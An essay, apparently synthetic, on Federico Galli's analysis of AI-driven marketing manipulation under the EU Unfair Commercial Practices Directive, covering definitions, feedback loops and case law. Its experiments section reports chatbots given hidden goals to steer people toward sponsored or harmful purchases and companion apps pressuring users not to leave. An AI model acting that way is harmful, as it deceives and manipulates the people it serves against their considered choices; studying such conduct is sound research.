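# Federico Galli on AI-driven consumer manipulation and EU fair marketing law

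## Galli's article and the directive it examines

*AI and consumer manipulation* (2020) is an article by the Italian legal scholar Federico Galli about how learning algorithms in marketing affect consumers' ability to choose freely. Galli asks whether existing European Union (EU) law against unfair selling can deal with manipulation by such algorithms, or whether legislators have to change it. He focuses mainly on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), which the EU adopted in 2005. A directive is an EU law that each member state has to carry over into its national law. The UCPD is still in force, and the European Commission has included it in a review of digital fairness in EU consumer law.

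In 2020, Galli thought the directive's wording was broad enough to cover AI-driven marketing. But he also thought its drafters had designed the whole directive around an older kind of advertising, which was public and the same for everyone.

### Where the article came from

Galli took a law degree at Bologna in 2017 and that autumn began a doctorate there, jointly with the University of Luxembourg, where his subject was computer science. The article grew out of the doctorate. He first set out part of the argument in a July 2019 blog post, *Commercial Manipulation in the Time of AI* (2019), and presented a paper that September at a graduate conference on the law of AI at Católica University in Lisbon. *Católica Law Review* published the finished article in May 2020 (volume 4, issue 2, pages 35–64). Galli has been a junior assistant professor at Bologna since November 2022, according to his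 *CV* (2026). The University of Bologna's staff page *Federico Galli* confirms the post, a fixed-term position in the Department of Legal Studies. In 2022 he also sat on the expert group for a Commission study of unfair commercial practices online.

In the blog post, Galli took a harder line than in the article on whether big data and personalisation were changing the nature of marketing. He argued that they were not, because sellers have always tried to know their customers and data only makes them better at it. He thought the new element was automated experimentation, in which an algorithm shows a person an advertisement, watches the response and keeps adjusting until the person clicks. He called this a move from "Know Your Customer" to "Make Them Click". By 2020 he also treated prediction as a source of risk, though he still thought only experimentation differed in kind from earlier marketing.

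Galli starts the article from a warning about "digital market manipulation" that the American legal scholar Ryan Calo gave in 2014. Calo used the term for technologies that let companies find and exploit the limits of each consumer's ability to pursue their own interests. Galli explains in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Business and EU Law on Fair Trading* (2021), that Calo was building on work from the late 1990s by Hanson and Kysar, who had argued that sellers can profit from consumers' irrationality because sellers control how information and choices are presented. Calo added large-scale data and connected devices, which let a seller adapt to one person at one moment. One of his examples is a shopper who mostly acts sensibly but is worn down by the hundredth decision of the day. A company could count the decisions she makes on her phone and press her hardest at that point.

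Galli narrows the subject in two ways. He leaves out political manipulation, the kind at issue in the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of Facebook data in election campaigns, and deals only with decisions that have economic value. These include buying and subscribing, but also clicking on an advertisement, consenting to the use of personal data or closing an account. His reason is that the law he is testing has always had consumers' economic interests as its concern. He calls this body of law "fair marketing law", meaning the part of consumer law that directly regulates fairness in advertising and marketing. (In the blog post and the thesis he calls the field "fair trading law".)

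In the article, Galli uses "AI" to mean algorithms that learn from experience to optimise particular tasks in marketing and customer management. He does not define AI in general, because a self-driving car and a personalised advertisement raise different legal problems.

### What the directive prohibits

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) applies to "commercial practices", meaning any act, omission, course of conduct or communication by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. The directive applies before, during and after a transaction, so it can cover how a company handles complaints or cancellations as well as how it advertises. The definition of "product" is also broad, and in the consolidated text of September 2026 it expressly includes digital services and digital content, which the 2005 version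 did not name.

Most of the prohibitions depend on a second term, the "transactional decision". This is any decision by a consumer about whether, how and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, keep it or give it up, or to use a contractual right connected with it. A decision to do nothing also counts, such as when someone sets out to cancel a subscription and then decides to leave it running.

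The basic prohibition is in Article 5, which lawyers call the general clause. A practice is unfair if it is contrary to professional diligence and materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour, or is likely to do so. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith in that line of business. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that the consumer takes a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken.

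Articles 6 and 7 set out separate rules for misleading practices. Article 6 covers false information and true information presented in a way that is likely to deceive. Article 7 covers a trader's omission of material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision.

Articles 8 and 9 deal with aggressive practices, which significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice, or are likely to, through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Galli is most concerned with undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, with or without a threat of force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Article 9 lists circumstances for a court to weigh, such as the timing of the practice, abusive language and obstacles the trader puts in the consumer's way.

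Finally, Annex I is a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The original version had thirty-one entries, including a ban on advertisements that directly urge children to buy. Only a revision of the directive can change the list.

The normal yardstick for practices outside the blacklist is the average consumer, a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The EU's Court of Justice developed this legal fiction in earlier cases on advertising and labelling. According to the recitals (the explanatory preamble), the test is not statistical, so judges use their own judgement about how a typical consumer would react and do not need a survey. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the yardstick becomes the average member of that group.

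The directive separately protects consumers who are vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. A court assesses a practice from the perspective of the average member of such a group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this.

### How a case proceeds

The directive's articles run from the general prohibition to the specific ones, but Galli notes in the thesis that in practice a court or authority should work through them in reverse order.

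| Order | Provision | What the enforcer has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blacklist (Annex I) | The practice matches an entry on the list |
| 2 | Misleading practices (Articles 6–7) or aggressive practices (Articles 8–9) | Deception, a material omission or improper pressure, plus an actual or likely effect on a transactional decision |
| 3 | General clause (Article 5) | A breach of professional diligence, plus actual or likely material distortion of economic behaviour |

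Suppose a company advertises a mobile game. If the advertisement directly tells children to buy the game, the blacklist prohibits it, whether or not any child obeyed. If the advertisement instead leaves out a monthly charge, the enforcer must show under Article 7 that the average consumer needed to know about the charge and would probably have decided differently. If the company has told no lies, left out nothing material and put no improper pressure on anyone, the enforcer can rely only on the general clause and must also prove a breach of professional diligence, which the rules on misleading and aggressive practices do not require.

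Member states enforce the directive, and each decides whether cases go to a court or a public authority and who may bring them, provided that people and organisations with a legitimate interest have some way to obtain a remedy. Penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Since a reform that took effect in May 2022, consumers can also claim remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract.

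Member states have much less freedom over the content of the rules. According to the European Commission's summary page, *Unfair commercial practices directive*, the law aims to boost consumer confidence and make it easier for businesses to trade across borders. Uniform rules serve the second aim, so the UCPD is a "maximum harmonisation" law, which means that within the field it covers, a national parliament may not be stricter than the directive, apart from exceptions such as financial services and property. This makes Galli's question more important, because a member state cannot simply pass a tougher general ban of its own if the UCPD turns out to handle algorithmic manipulation badly.

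The directive's main terms are so broad that they need interpretation. In the thesis, Galli counts 47 cases on the directive that the Court of Justice decided up to 2020. Twenty-nine concerned the alignment of national laws, and only four concerned the substance of consumer protection. Presumably national courts and authorities had done most of the interpreting by then.

### The argument in six steps

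Galli's argument in the 2020 article runs as follows.

1. Companies that use AI in marketing do so for profit. Galli takes his definition of manipulation from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice). He also takes from Sunstein the view that the case for legal intervention gets stronger as the manipulator's motive becomes more self-interested and the attempt more effective.
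2. AI makes such attempts more effective through prediction. Algorithms can infer personality traits, moods and levels of attention from social media profiles, language and video. A company can then fit the advertisement, the offer, the price or the layout of the website to the individual.
3. AI also works through feedback loops. The system tries something on a consumer, observes the response and adjusts its next attempt to get closer to the goal that the company has set. The company does not need to know much about the consumer beforehand, and manipulation can become a built-in feature of the interaction.
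4. The UCPD is flexible enough, on its wording, to cover these practices. A company with this much data and control over the setting of a purchase arguably holds a position of power, so exploiting that position could amount to undue influence. The general clause is a fallback. Both apply to practices that are merely likely to affect consumers, which suits a technology that works with probabilities.
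5. The concepts behind the wording fit badly. The average consumer is too rational, the category of vulnerable consumers is too narrow, and professional diligence has had little elaboration. Personalisation adds what Galli calls "personalised harm", meaning harm from a practice fitted to one person that might not harm anyone else. And since nobody else sees the practice, public oversight of the traditional kind has little to work with.
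6. New rules are therefore necessary. The EU's 2019 reform of consumer law mostly requires traders to disclose things, such as how they rank offers and whether an algorithm has personalised a price. Galli finds more promising ideas in the DETOUR Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019, under which large platforms would have to disclose their behavioural experiments on users. He draws two suggestions from it for the EU: outside scrutiny of algorithms and experiments, and design standards that industry bodies would write under independent supervision.

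### From the article to the thesis and the book

Galli defended the thesis in May 2021. It covers far more marketing practices than the article, including consumer surveillance, emotion analysis and voice assistants, and its legal part is organised around two concepts, manipulation and vulnerability. Springer published his book *Algorithmic marketing and EU law on unfair commercial practices* in 2022. The book keeps both concepts and adds newer EU policy, including the AI Act, although Galli had predicted in the thesis that there would be no single "Artificial Intelligence Act".

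In the thesis, Galli also describes the split verdict of 2020 in clearer terms, borrowing the legal theorist Roger Brownsword's distinction between two kinds of disconnection between law and technology. In a descriptive disconnection, the words of a rule no longer match the technology in use. In a normative disconnection, the words may still apply, but the technology puts in doubt the values or policy choices behind the rule. A ban on misleading "printed advertisements" would have the descriptive problem with a voice assistant, because nothing is in print. A duty to give consumers information would still apply to the assistant, but it would have the normative problem if the assistant influenced people in ways that information does nothing to prevent.

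Galli finds no descriptive disconnection in the UCPD. Its definition of a commercial practice applies whatever technology a trader uses, and when the Commission proposed the directive, it said the general clause would let the law adapt to changing technologies. He worries only about normative disconnection. The rules date from the early 2000s, and the legislative process behind them began in the 1980s, before companies recorded consumer behaviour on a large scale or automated their decisions about it. In the thesis, he concludes that unfair trading law could become a powerful instrument against these practices, provided legislators rethink its basic concepts.

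## What counts as manipulation, and how AI increases it

All advertising tries to change what people buy, so Galli needs a definition of manipulation that does not cover ordinary selling. He borrows Sunstein's, which counts influence as manipulation only if it does not "sufficiently" engage reflective choice. Sunstein (2015) explains in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that without the word "sufficiently", the definition would also cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice. Manipulation on this view comes in degrees. Subliminal advertising is a clear case, and a vivid presentation of a mortgage's advantages is a borderline one.

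Both scholars explain the definition with psychologist Daniel Kahneman's popular distinction between "System 1" thinking, which is fast and automatic, and "System 2" thinking, which is slow and deliberate. System 1 often works well but has predictable biases, such as relying too heavily on one piece of information. A manipulator typically exploits one of these biases and keeps the person from using System 2.

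### When manipulation justifies a legal response

Some manipulation is welcome, for example to a smoker who desperately wants to quit. Sunstein thinks the objection to manipulation is stronger when the manipulator is self-interested and when the manipulation succeeds in bypassing the person's deliberation. If both are true, he sees good reason for an ethical taboo and "perhaps legal constraints". Galli turns this into a firmer rule for when the law should intervene. Sunstein is more reluctant because he thinks manipulation is so common, and so often harmless, that the burdens of regulating it would generally far outweigh the benefits.

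Two of Galli's own examples do not clearly meet both conditions. He says graphic warnings on cigarette packets exploit attentional bias, the tendency of recurring thoughts to affect what people notice. The warnings are therefore manipulative on his reading, but a government that wants fewer people to smoke is not seeking profit. An insurance company that describes a horrible situation in which its policy would help does stand to gain, but it is less clear that the company bypasses anyone's deliberation. Readers know that insurers want to sell insurance and can still weigh the premium against the risk, so this looks like mild manipulation at most.

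In another example, a company's algorithm calculates expected revenue when choosing whether to show a free video or a paid one. If it shows the paid video for the revenue, Galli says, the company acts in its own interest and against the consumer's. That may be true, but it only establishes the company's motive. A supermarket does much the same thing when it puts its expensive pasta at eye level. A viewer who sees the price and can easily find the free video is as able to deliberate as before.

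Galli accepts that companies are self-interested "by definition", although their interests sometimes coincide with the consumer's. The motive condition therefore excludes very little commercial conduct, and the claim that AI increases manipulation depends almost entirely on whether AI makes companies better at bypassing consumers' deliberation. Showing that AI helps companies sell more would not be enough, since honest, well-targeted advertising also increases sales.

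### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

In 2019, the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Cigarette warnings would not qualify, because smokers can see what the pictures are for. The insurance advertisement probably would not qualify either. The paid video might, if the viewer did not know that expected revenue determined what she saw and the choice of video exploited a weakness in her decision-making.

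The two definitions differ most over disclosure. If manipulation has to be hidden, telling people about it should end it. Sunstein argues that a person's consent can justify manipulation but transparency cannot. A shopper may know that a countdown clock is there to rush her and still feel rushed.

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein keeps the core of his view but qualifies it. He calls manipulation "often (not always)" a kind of trickery and says that no definition captures all of it. In the opening chapter, *Defining Manipulation*, he changes his wording to influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Manipulation is therefore still often hidden, but it does not have to be. In one of the chapter's test cases, which is close to Galli's subject, a social media platform's AI learns which videos each user will click on, until some users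 seem addicted.

The book gives only limited support to Galli's position on the law. Sunstein now wants a moral right not to be manipulated, but he would start the legal right by banning the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that cost people money, neither of which requires AI. He also expects AI to do consumers some good. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence*, Sunstein (2025) proposes "Choice Engines", AI systems that would help people overcome poor information and their own biases.

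### Prediction

Galli describes two ways AI makes manipulation more effective, and the simpler is prediction. A researcher or company typically starts with people who have filled in a personality questionnaire. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that connect their answers with other data, such as the pages they like on Facebook or the words they use. It can then estimate the personality of people who never saw the questionnaire. It usually estimates the "Big Five", a standard set of traits that includes extraversion, neuroticism and openness to experience. The output is a probability, which the company uses to decide what to show or offer the customer.

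A company can predict a consumer's traits without being able to bypass their deliberation. Suppose a shop correctly infers that a customer is anxious. It still needs a message that works better on anxious people, and the message is manipulative only if it works by cutting the customer's reasoning short. It might instead work by telling the customer something they reasonably want to know, such as that they can return the goods. Galli partly concedes this. He cites experiments in which personalising a website made people happier, and claims only that prediction raises the risk of manipulation. He thinks the risk is serious because some traits and moods make people easier to exploit, and a company that exploits them through an algorithm will generally not tell them.

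### Feedback loops

Galli thinks feedback loops change marketing more deeply. The company sets a goal, such as a click, and gives the algorithm a set of actions to try, such as different versions of an advertisement. Many such systems use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties which actions best achieve a goal.

Companies can also learn from experiments what causes a sale, which past data often cannot show. People who look at prams may be likely to buy nappies, but showing them more prams will not necessarily sell more nappies. A system can test whether it does by trying it and tracking sales.

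Suppose an online shop has two versions of an offer for the same product at the same price. The plain version states the price, and the limited-time version adds, truthfully, that the offer ends at noon the next day. The shop's system shows each version on 10,000 randomly chosen visits and records sales by customer profile and time of day.

| Visits (for each version) | Sales, plain offer | Sales, limited-time offer |
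|---|---|---|
| Profile A after midnight (500) | 10 (2%) | 30 (6%) |
| All other visits (9,500) | 390 (4.1%) | 370 (3.9%) |
| Total (10,000) | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) |

The system keeps a separate average for each combination of profile, time and offer, so it detects that the deadline triples sales to profile A after midnight. A manager who looked only at the totals would conclude that the deadline makes no difference.

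The arithmetic is simple. Let $Q$ be the average number of sales per showing, $r$ the result of the latest showing (1 for a sale, 0 for no sale) and $n$ the number of showings so far, including the latest. After each showing, the system calculates

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \frac{r - Q_{\text{old}}}{n}$$

Say the system has shown the limited-time offer to profile A after midnight 499 times and made 29 sales, an average of 0.0581. The next customer buys. The new average is 0.0581 + (1 − 0.0581)/500, or 0.0600. If she had not bought, the average would have dropped to 0.0580. From then on, the system mostly shows these customers whichever offer has the higher average, and now and then tries the other one in case things have changed. (A full reinforcement learning system can also plan ahead. It might learn to hold back a discount tonight because doing so tends to produce a larger sale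 next week.)

These numbers don't show why the deadline works. The customers in profile A may be tired and easy to hurry, or they may be nurses coming off a late shift who have already compared prices and are glad of a reason to stop looking. By Sunstein's definition, the offer may well be manipulative in the first case and is probably harmless in the second. The system would act the same way in both, and the shop would not know which case it was dealing with.

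This is a problem for the definition that Galli borrowed. Sunstein argued in 2015 that manipulation requires an intentional manipulator, whereas Galli says it can be a by-product of how businesses and consumers interact. The shop in the example intends to sell, but nobody intends to exploit tired people. One could place the intention in the decision to set a sales goal and let the system run, though that stretches the meaning of "intention". *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises the same concern about AI more generally, that without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Sunstein now writes of manipulators "often aided by (or consisting of)" AI, which at least allows for manipulation that no human planned.

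### Experiments on personality-matched advertising

The best-known test of prediction is a set of three field experiments on Facebook that the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017. They used people's Facebook likes to pick out audiences who were probably high or low in extraversion or in openness to experience, then showed them advertisements that either matched the trait or did not. The campaigns reached over 3.5 million people, and matching produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. But sales were very low in the largest experiment, for a beauty retailer, where about 3.1 million people saw the advertisements and 390 bought something. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* points out that Matz and colleagues did not claim that an advertiser could successfully target every individual.

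Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that people had not been randomly assigned to the advertisements. Facebook's software selected who within an audience saw each advertisement, favouring people who seemed likely to respond, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience could have reached different sorts of people. In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such software can threaten the validity of field studies, but thought it unlikely to explain their pattern of results. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that the problem affects advertising research generally, because platforms deliver each advertisement to its own optimised mix of users. The software suspected of causing the error works much like Galli's feedback loops.

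Later work avoids this problem but moves further from real purchases. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), participants rated AI-written advertisements for an iPhone. For the advertisement written to appeal to extraverts, participants who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more on average. The corresponding effect for openness was smaller and statistically uncertain.

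I don't think either set of results tells us much about manipulation in Sunstein's sense.

 An extravert may simply enjoy an advertisement about parties, and buy the product after as much thought as anyone else.

### Experiments with chatbots

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly test conversation, which Galli's 2020 article does not discuss. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a real purchase. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

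| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The accuracy figures count participants who noticed no bias as zero.)

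Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect. The labels did not reduce that effect by a statistically significant amount. This fits Sunstein's view that transparency does not cure manipulation, but we would expect the same result if the chatbot had argued well for books that people were happy to read.

Salvi and colleagues have some evidence on that point. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, from roughly a third. Sunstein says a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation. Some participants may have felt betrayed,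 but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

The sponsored books were a random selection, so choosing one was not obviously a mistake. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, deliberately included bad options in their experiment. Their 233 participants dealt with either emotional problems or imaginary purchases, such as a fitness tracker. Each purchase had one good option and three harmful ones, including a product that did not exist and a cheap one with costly subscription fees. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. When the agent had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, about 60% of the purchase decisions shifted towards harmful options. With a neutral agent, the figure was 28% in the paper's results section and 36% in its abstract. Giving the agent a list of established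 manipulation tactics did not significantly increase the harmful shifts.

These results are closer to what worries Galli, because participants ended up preferring options that were worse for the imaginary buyer they were asked to play. But they were not choosing for their own needs and budget, and no real money was at stake. Every agent, including the neutral one, also had access to the participant's personality traits, so the experiment cannot show whether personalisation contributed to the results.

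In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent scripted goodbyes to six apps already on the market that offer users an artificial friend or partner. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user talking, with rates for individual apps ranging from 13.5% to 59%. The sixth, a wellness app, never did so. The researchers could see only the replies, so they could not tell whether a designer had planned them or the software had learned them.

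In a follow-up experiment with 1,161 people, De Freitas and colleagues compared such replies with a polite goodbye. Participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds after the polite goodbye and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity and anger helped to explain why people kept talking, but enjoyment did not. The researchers coded a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. This is probably the best evidence here of influence that works against a person's considered choice, although it concerns time and messages, not purchases. The tactics also carried a risk for the company, because in another experiment they made people more inclined to abandon the app.

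### The "nothing new" objection

Galli argues that AI gives companies far more detailed and sensitive information than they had before. He also argues that it changes what marketing is, because companies now design their interactions with customers in advance to steer them towards an outcome. He is replying to sceptics, who have long said that each new marketing technology causes a panic about persuasion and then turns out either to work less well than people feared or to be much the same as what sellers already did.

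The point about information seems right, although Matz's experiments suggest that the gain from it can be small in absolute terms. The claim about a change in nature is harder to defend in full. Mail-order companies in the 1920s already printed coded coupons to find out which of two advertisements sold more. The system behind the midnight offer works faster, finds a separate answer for each small group of customers, and has no one looking at the result and wondering why it works. The last difference matters because a person who noticed that an offer sold mainly to exhausted people could decide to stop using it.

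Galli goes further and calls the result "behavioural engineering", in which companies can "reliably produce the specific behaviour" they select. The evidence does not support this claim. In Salvi's experiment, a chatbot instructed to persuade still failed with almost four in ten participants. But the chatbot experiments do not rule out stronger effects, because none of them tested a system that learns from a consumer's responses over weeks or months, which is the case Galli worries about most.

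Part of the problem is that Galli treats causality as certainty, most clearly in an earlier blog post, where he wrote that a learning system's predictive power grows until it "approximates causality (certainty)". But a company can be certain that an offer causes extra sales without being certain that a given customer will buy. In the invented example, the shop has good evidence that the deadline triples its sales to profile A after midnight, yet 94% of those customers still buy nothing. The experiments support the more modest claim that AI can shift the odds of a choice, sometimes by a lot and often without people noticing. Galli may not need more than that for his legal argument, since the directive also covers practices that are merely likely to change a consumer's decision.

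## Whether the bans on misleading and aggressive practices apply

The midnight offer from the previous section is a hard case for the directive because nothing in it is false, including the deadline, and the shop does not know why the offer works so well on one group of late-night customers.

An enforcer would start with the blacklist, which bans traders from falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time to rush consumers. Terryn and Martos Marquez, in *AI and Consumer Protection*, give fake countdown timers as an example. The shop does withdraw its offer at noon, so this ban does not apply. It would apply if the shop offered the same price every night with a new noon deadline.

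### Misleading practices

By 2021, Galli thought Article 6 allowed courts to use findings from behavioural science, because the layout of a page can deceive people even when every fact on it is correct. But the presentation still has to deceive them about something, such as the price or the product. A real deadline in large red type doesn't deceive customers, because what it leads them to believe is true.

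The better argument is that the shop did not tell the customer that software had picked the deadline for her because people with her profile buy more when they see one late at night. She might well want to know that, but under Article 7 the enforcer has to show that the average consumer needs the information to make an informed decision. Legislators have settled that question for only a few kinds of personalisation.

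They did so in the Omnibus Directive of 2019, the reform that Galli discusses in the article. If consumers can search for products from different sellers, the trader must now give them general information about the main parameters that determine the ranking and how much each one matters. The reform also added search results that hide paid placement to the blacklist. The Consumer Rights Directive separately requires traders to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. Terryn and Martos Marquez point out that the trader does not have to reveal the algorithm or say how it adjusted the price for a particular person.

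None of these duties covers the midnight offer, because the shop is selling its own product and charges everyone the same price. An enforcer could still rely on the general wording of Article 7, but a court might reasonably ask why legislators who had just dealt with personalised prices did not mention personalised deadlines.

Galli's more basic complaint is that the new rules require companies to inform consumers but do not forbid anything. A company may use an algorithm to influence people through rankings or prices as long as it says so. He adds that the reform does not deal with other methods, such as emotional tricks or framing. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues supports his first point, since "Sponsored" labels did little to make a chatbot less persuasive.

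In 2021, Galli saw more use in disclosure than he had a year earlier, because competitors, consumer groups and academics can use it to monitor companies even if shoppers never read it. This is a good argument for disclosure, but a general description of ranking parameters would not reveal that an offer sells mainly to exhausted people. Galli still concluded that no form of information could close the gap in power between companies and consumers, because the gap is partly technical.

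Regulators have had some success using the rules on misleading practices against companies whose business depends on data. In November 2018, the Italian competition and consumer authority fined Facebook €10 million for two practices, one misleading and the other involving undue influence. In the misleading practice, Facebook stressed that its service was free without adequately telling people who were signing up that it would use their data commercially.

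### Undue influence and the position of power

According to Max-EuP's *Commercial Practices, Aggressive*, the rules on misleading practices protect the basis on which consumers choose, while those on aggressive practices protect their freedom to choose. This is why undue influence looks promising to Galli, since a company can tell a customer everything and still interfere with her freedom.

An enforcer must first show that the shop exploited a position of power over the consumer. Galli argued in 2020 that this power comes from the company's data and its control over the setting and terms of the transaction. The directive does not define power, and the Court of Justice had not defined it either when Galli wrote about it again in 2021. De Mari Casareto dal Verme (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Neuroscience and Emotional Data*, follows earlier commentators in interpreting power broadly,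 to include both economic and intellectual domination.

On Galli's reading, the shop has power over its midnight customers because it controls the page and can see from its records which version works on whom. But nearly every online shop controls its own page, and many run tests of this kind. If that is enough for a position of power, this part of the definition excludes very few online sellers, and the other parts have to separate fair practices from unfair ones. Johann Laux, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, whose work Terryn and Martos Marquez cite, made a narrower case in 2021 about algorithmic targeting by companies with market power. Their argument would fit a dominant platform much better than a small shop.

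### Does soft influence apply pressure?

The next requirement is pressure, which poses the most serious difficulty for Galli's argument. The legal scholar Eliza Mik thinks undue influence is of no practical use against algorithmic marketing, because it clearly does not apply pressure. Anne-Lise Sibony, who works on behavioural science and EU law, similarly holds that the concept leaves no room for soft forms of influence. A recommendation system, for example, puts some products at the top of the page and others further down, without pressuring the shopper.

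Galli did not answer this objection in 2020. A year later he argued that the answer depends entirely on what "pressure" means, which the directive does not specify. He cited the Cambridge Dictionary, which gives one meaning as trying to make someone do something "by arguing, persuading". He also drew on critics of nudging, who distinguish between having an opportunity to choose otherwise and being able to use it in practice. For example, a shopper may be formally free to ignore the first ten results, but that freedom matters little if hardly anyone manages to exercise it.

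The dictionary definition of pressure is too broad. If persuading someone counts as pressure, so does every advertisement, and the word no longer limits anything. The distinction between opportunity and exercise is more useful because it helps to show that soft influence can reduce a person's freedom of choice. But the directive also requires that the trader reduce that freedom by applying pressure, and a well-chosen default setting can reduce it without any pressure.

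Galli's best practical example was the second half of the Italian case against Facebook. Facebook had switched on the sharing of data with third-party websites and apps by default, and it warned users that they would lose features if they switched it off. The authority found that the default and the exaggerated warnings together amounted to undue influence. But a court in Rome annulled this part of the decision in January 2020, while upholding the finding on the "free" service, and Italy's highest administrative court left that result in place in March 2021.

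Galli eventually wrote that the ban on aggressive practices would be hard to use against algorithms that guide people without closing off their options. He wanted clearer guidance and suggested adding particular algorithmic practices to the blacklist. He had been more confident in 2020, when he presented undue influence as the most natural fit.

### What the Court of Justice counts as pressure

Three judgments matter most to Galli's discussion, and two of them depend on the blacklist. In *Purely Creative* (2012), companies told people they had won a prize, then made them pay to claim it. The Court said this exploits the psychological effect of having won something and leads to decisions that are "not always rational". Galli takes the judgment as a sign that the law can deal with psychological exploitation. That is partly fair, but the companies had broken a specific ban on prizes that are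 fake or cost money to claim, so nobody had to prove pressure.

*Wind Tre* (2018) was about defaults, as two phone companies had sold SIM cards with paid services already switched on. According to Agence Europe's *Selling SIM cards containing pre-activated chargeable services*, the Court held that this is an aggressive practice if the seller has not told the consumer beforehand. The Court accepted that an average consumer might not have the skills to change the settings. But it again relied on the blacklist, this time the ban on demanding payment for products the consumer did not order, and avoided deciding what undue influence means.

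In *Orange Polska* (case C-628/17, 2019), the Court had to decide whether a practice was aggressive. A Polish telecoms company sent a courier with the contract, and the customer had to decide whether to sign while the courier waited. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself. For a practice to be aggressive, the influence need not be unlawful, but the trader must actively apply a certain degree of pressure that forces the consumer's will. Agence Europe's *Court clarifies notion of unfair commercial practice* reports that the Court attached great weight to whether customers had been able to read the contract terms before the visit. But a lack of earlier access would not, on its own, have made the practice aggressive.

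Further conduct that makes the consumer "feel uncomfortable" and confuses their thinking would have been enough. The Court gave the examples of the courier saying that he would get a bad report from his employer if the customer did not sign, or announcing that anyone who delayed would get less favourable terms later.

The second example is close to the midnight offer, where the customer is also told that she will lose the price if she waits. It gives Galli a better reply to Mik and Sibony than the dictionary does, because it shows that a few words about a deadline can count as pressure even without a threat.

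The two situations are still quite different, because the courier's customer has a stranger at the door and has to answer on the spot, while the midnight customer can close the page, sleep and come back with several hours to spare. The blacklist prohibits only false claims about limited time, which suggests that true deadlines are normally allowed. A court would probably want something more, such as a deadline of three minutes or a pop-up that returned each time she tried to leave.

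*ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019), a post on a blog about European consumer law, criticises the judgment as too restrictive. It objects that the Court did not engage with the average consumer standard at all, so it remains unclear how much pressure a consumer is expected to withstand. The uncertainty is worse in digital cases, where there is rarely someone physically present whose behaviour a judge can assess.

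Later rulings have not removed it. In a 2021 case about advertisements that looked like emails in users' inboxes (C-102/20), the Court held that they could be "persistent and unwanted solicitations", but those are banned by another entry on the blacklist. In *Compass Banca* (2024), a lender had offered customers a personal loan together with unrelated insurance. The Court held that this was not automatically aggressive, so an authority would have to look for undue influence in the facts of each case.

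### The effect on the consumer's decision

Even if a court accepted that the deadline was pressure, it would still have to find that the deadline significantly limited the customer's ability to make an informed decision. She knew the price and the product, and the deadline was real. If she was exhausted, she may have been unable to weigh these facts, but a court could not establish that from the sales figures.

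The last step is causation, and Galli's article needs a correction here. He says the directive "does not require a causal link" between a practice and the actual distortion of behaviour. Nobody has to prove that a consumer's behaviour actually changed. But Article 8, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 8 Aggressive commercial practices*, still requires a causal link, because the practice must impair the consumer's freedom and "thereby" cause, or be likely to cause, a different transactional decision.

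A company that runs feedback loops may have better evidence on this point than most enforcers of ordinary advertising law ever get. The shop showed visitors one offer or the other at random, so the deadline probably caused about 20 of the 30 sales to the late-night group.

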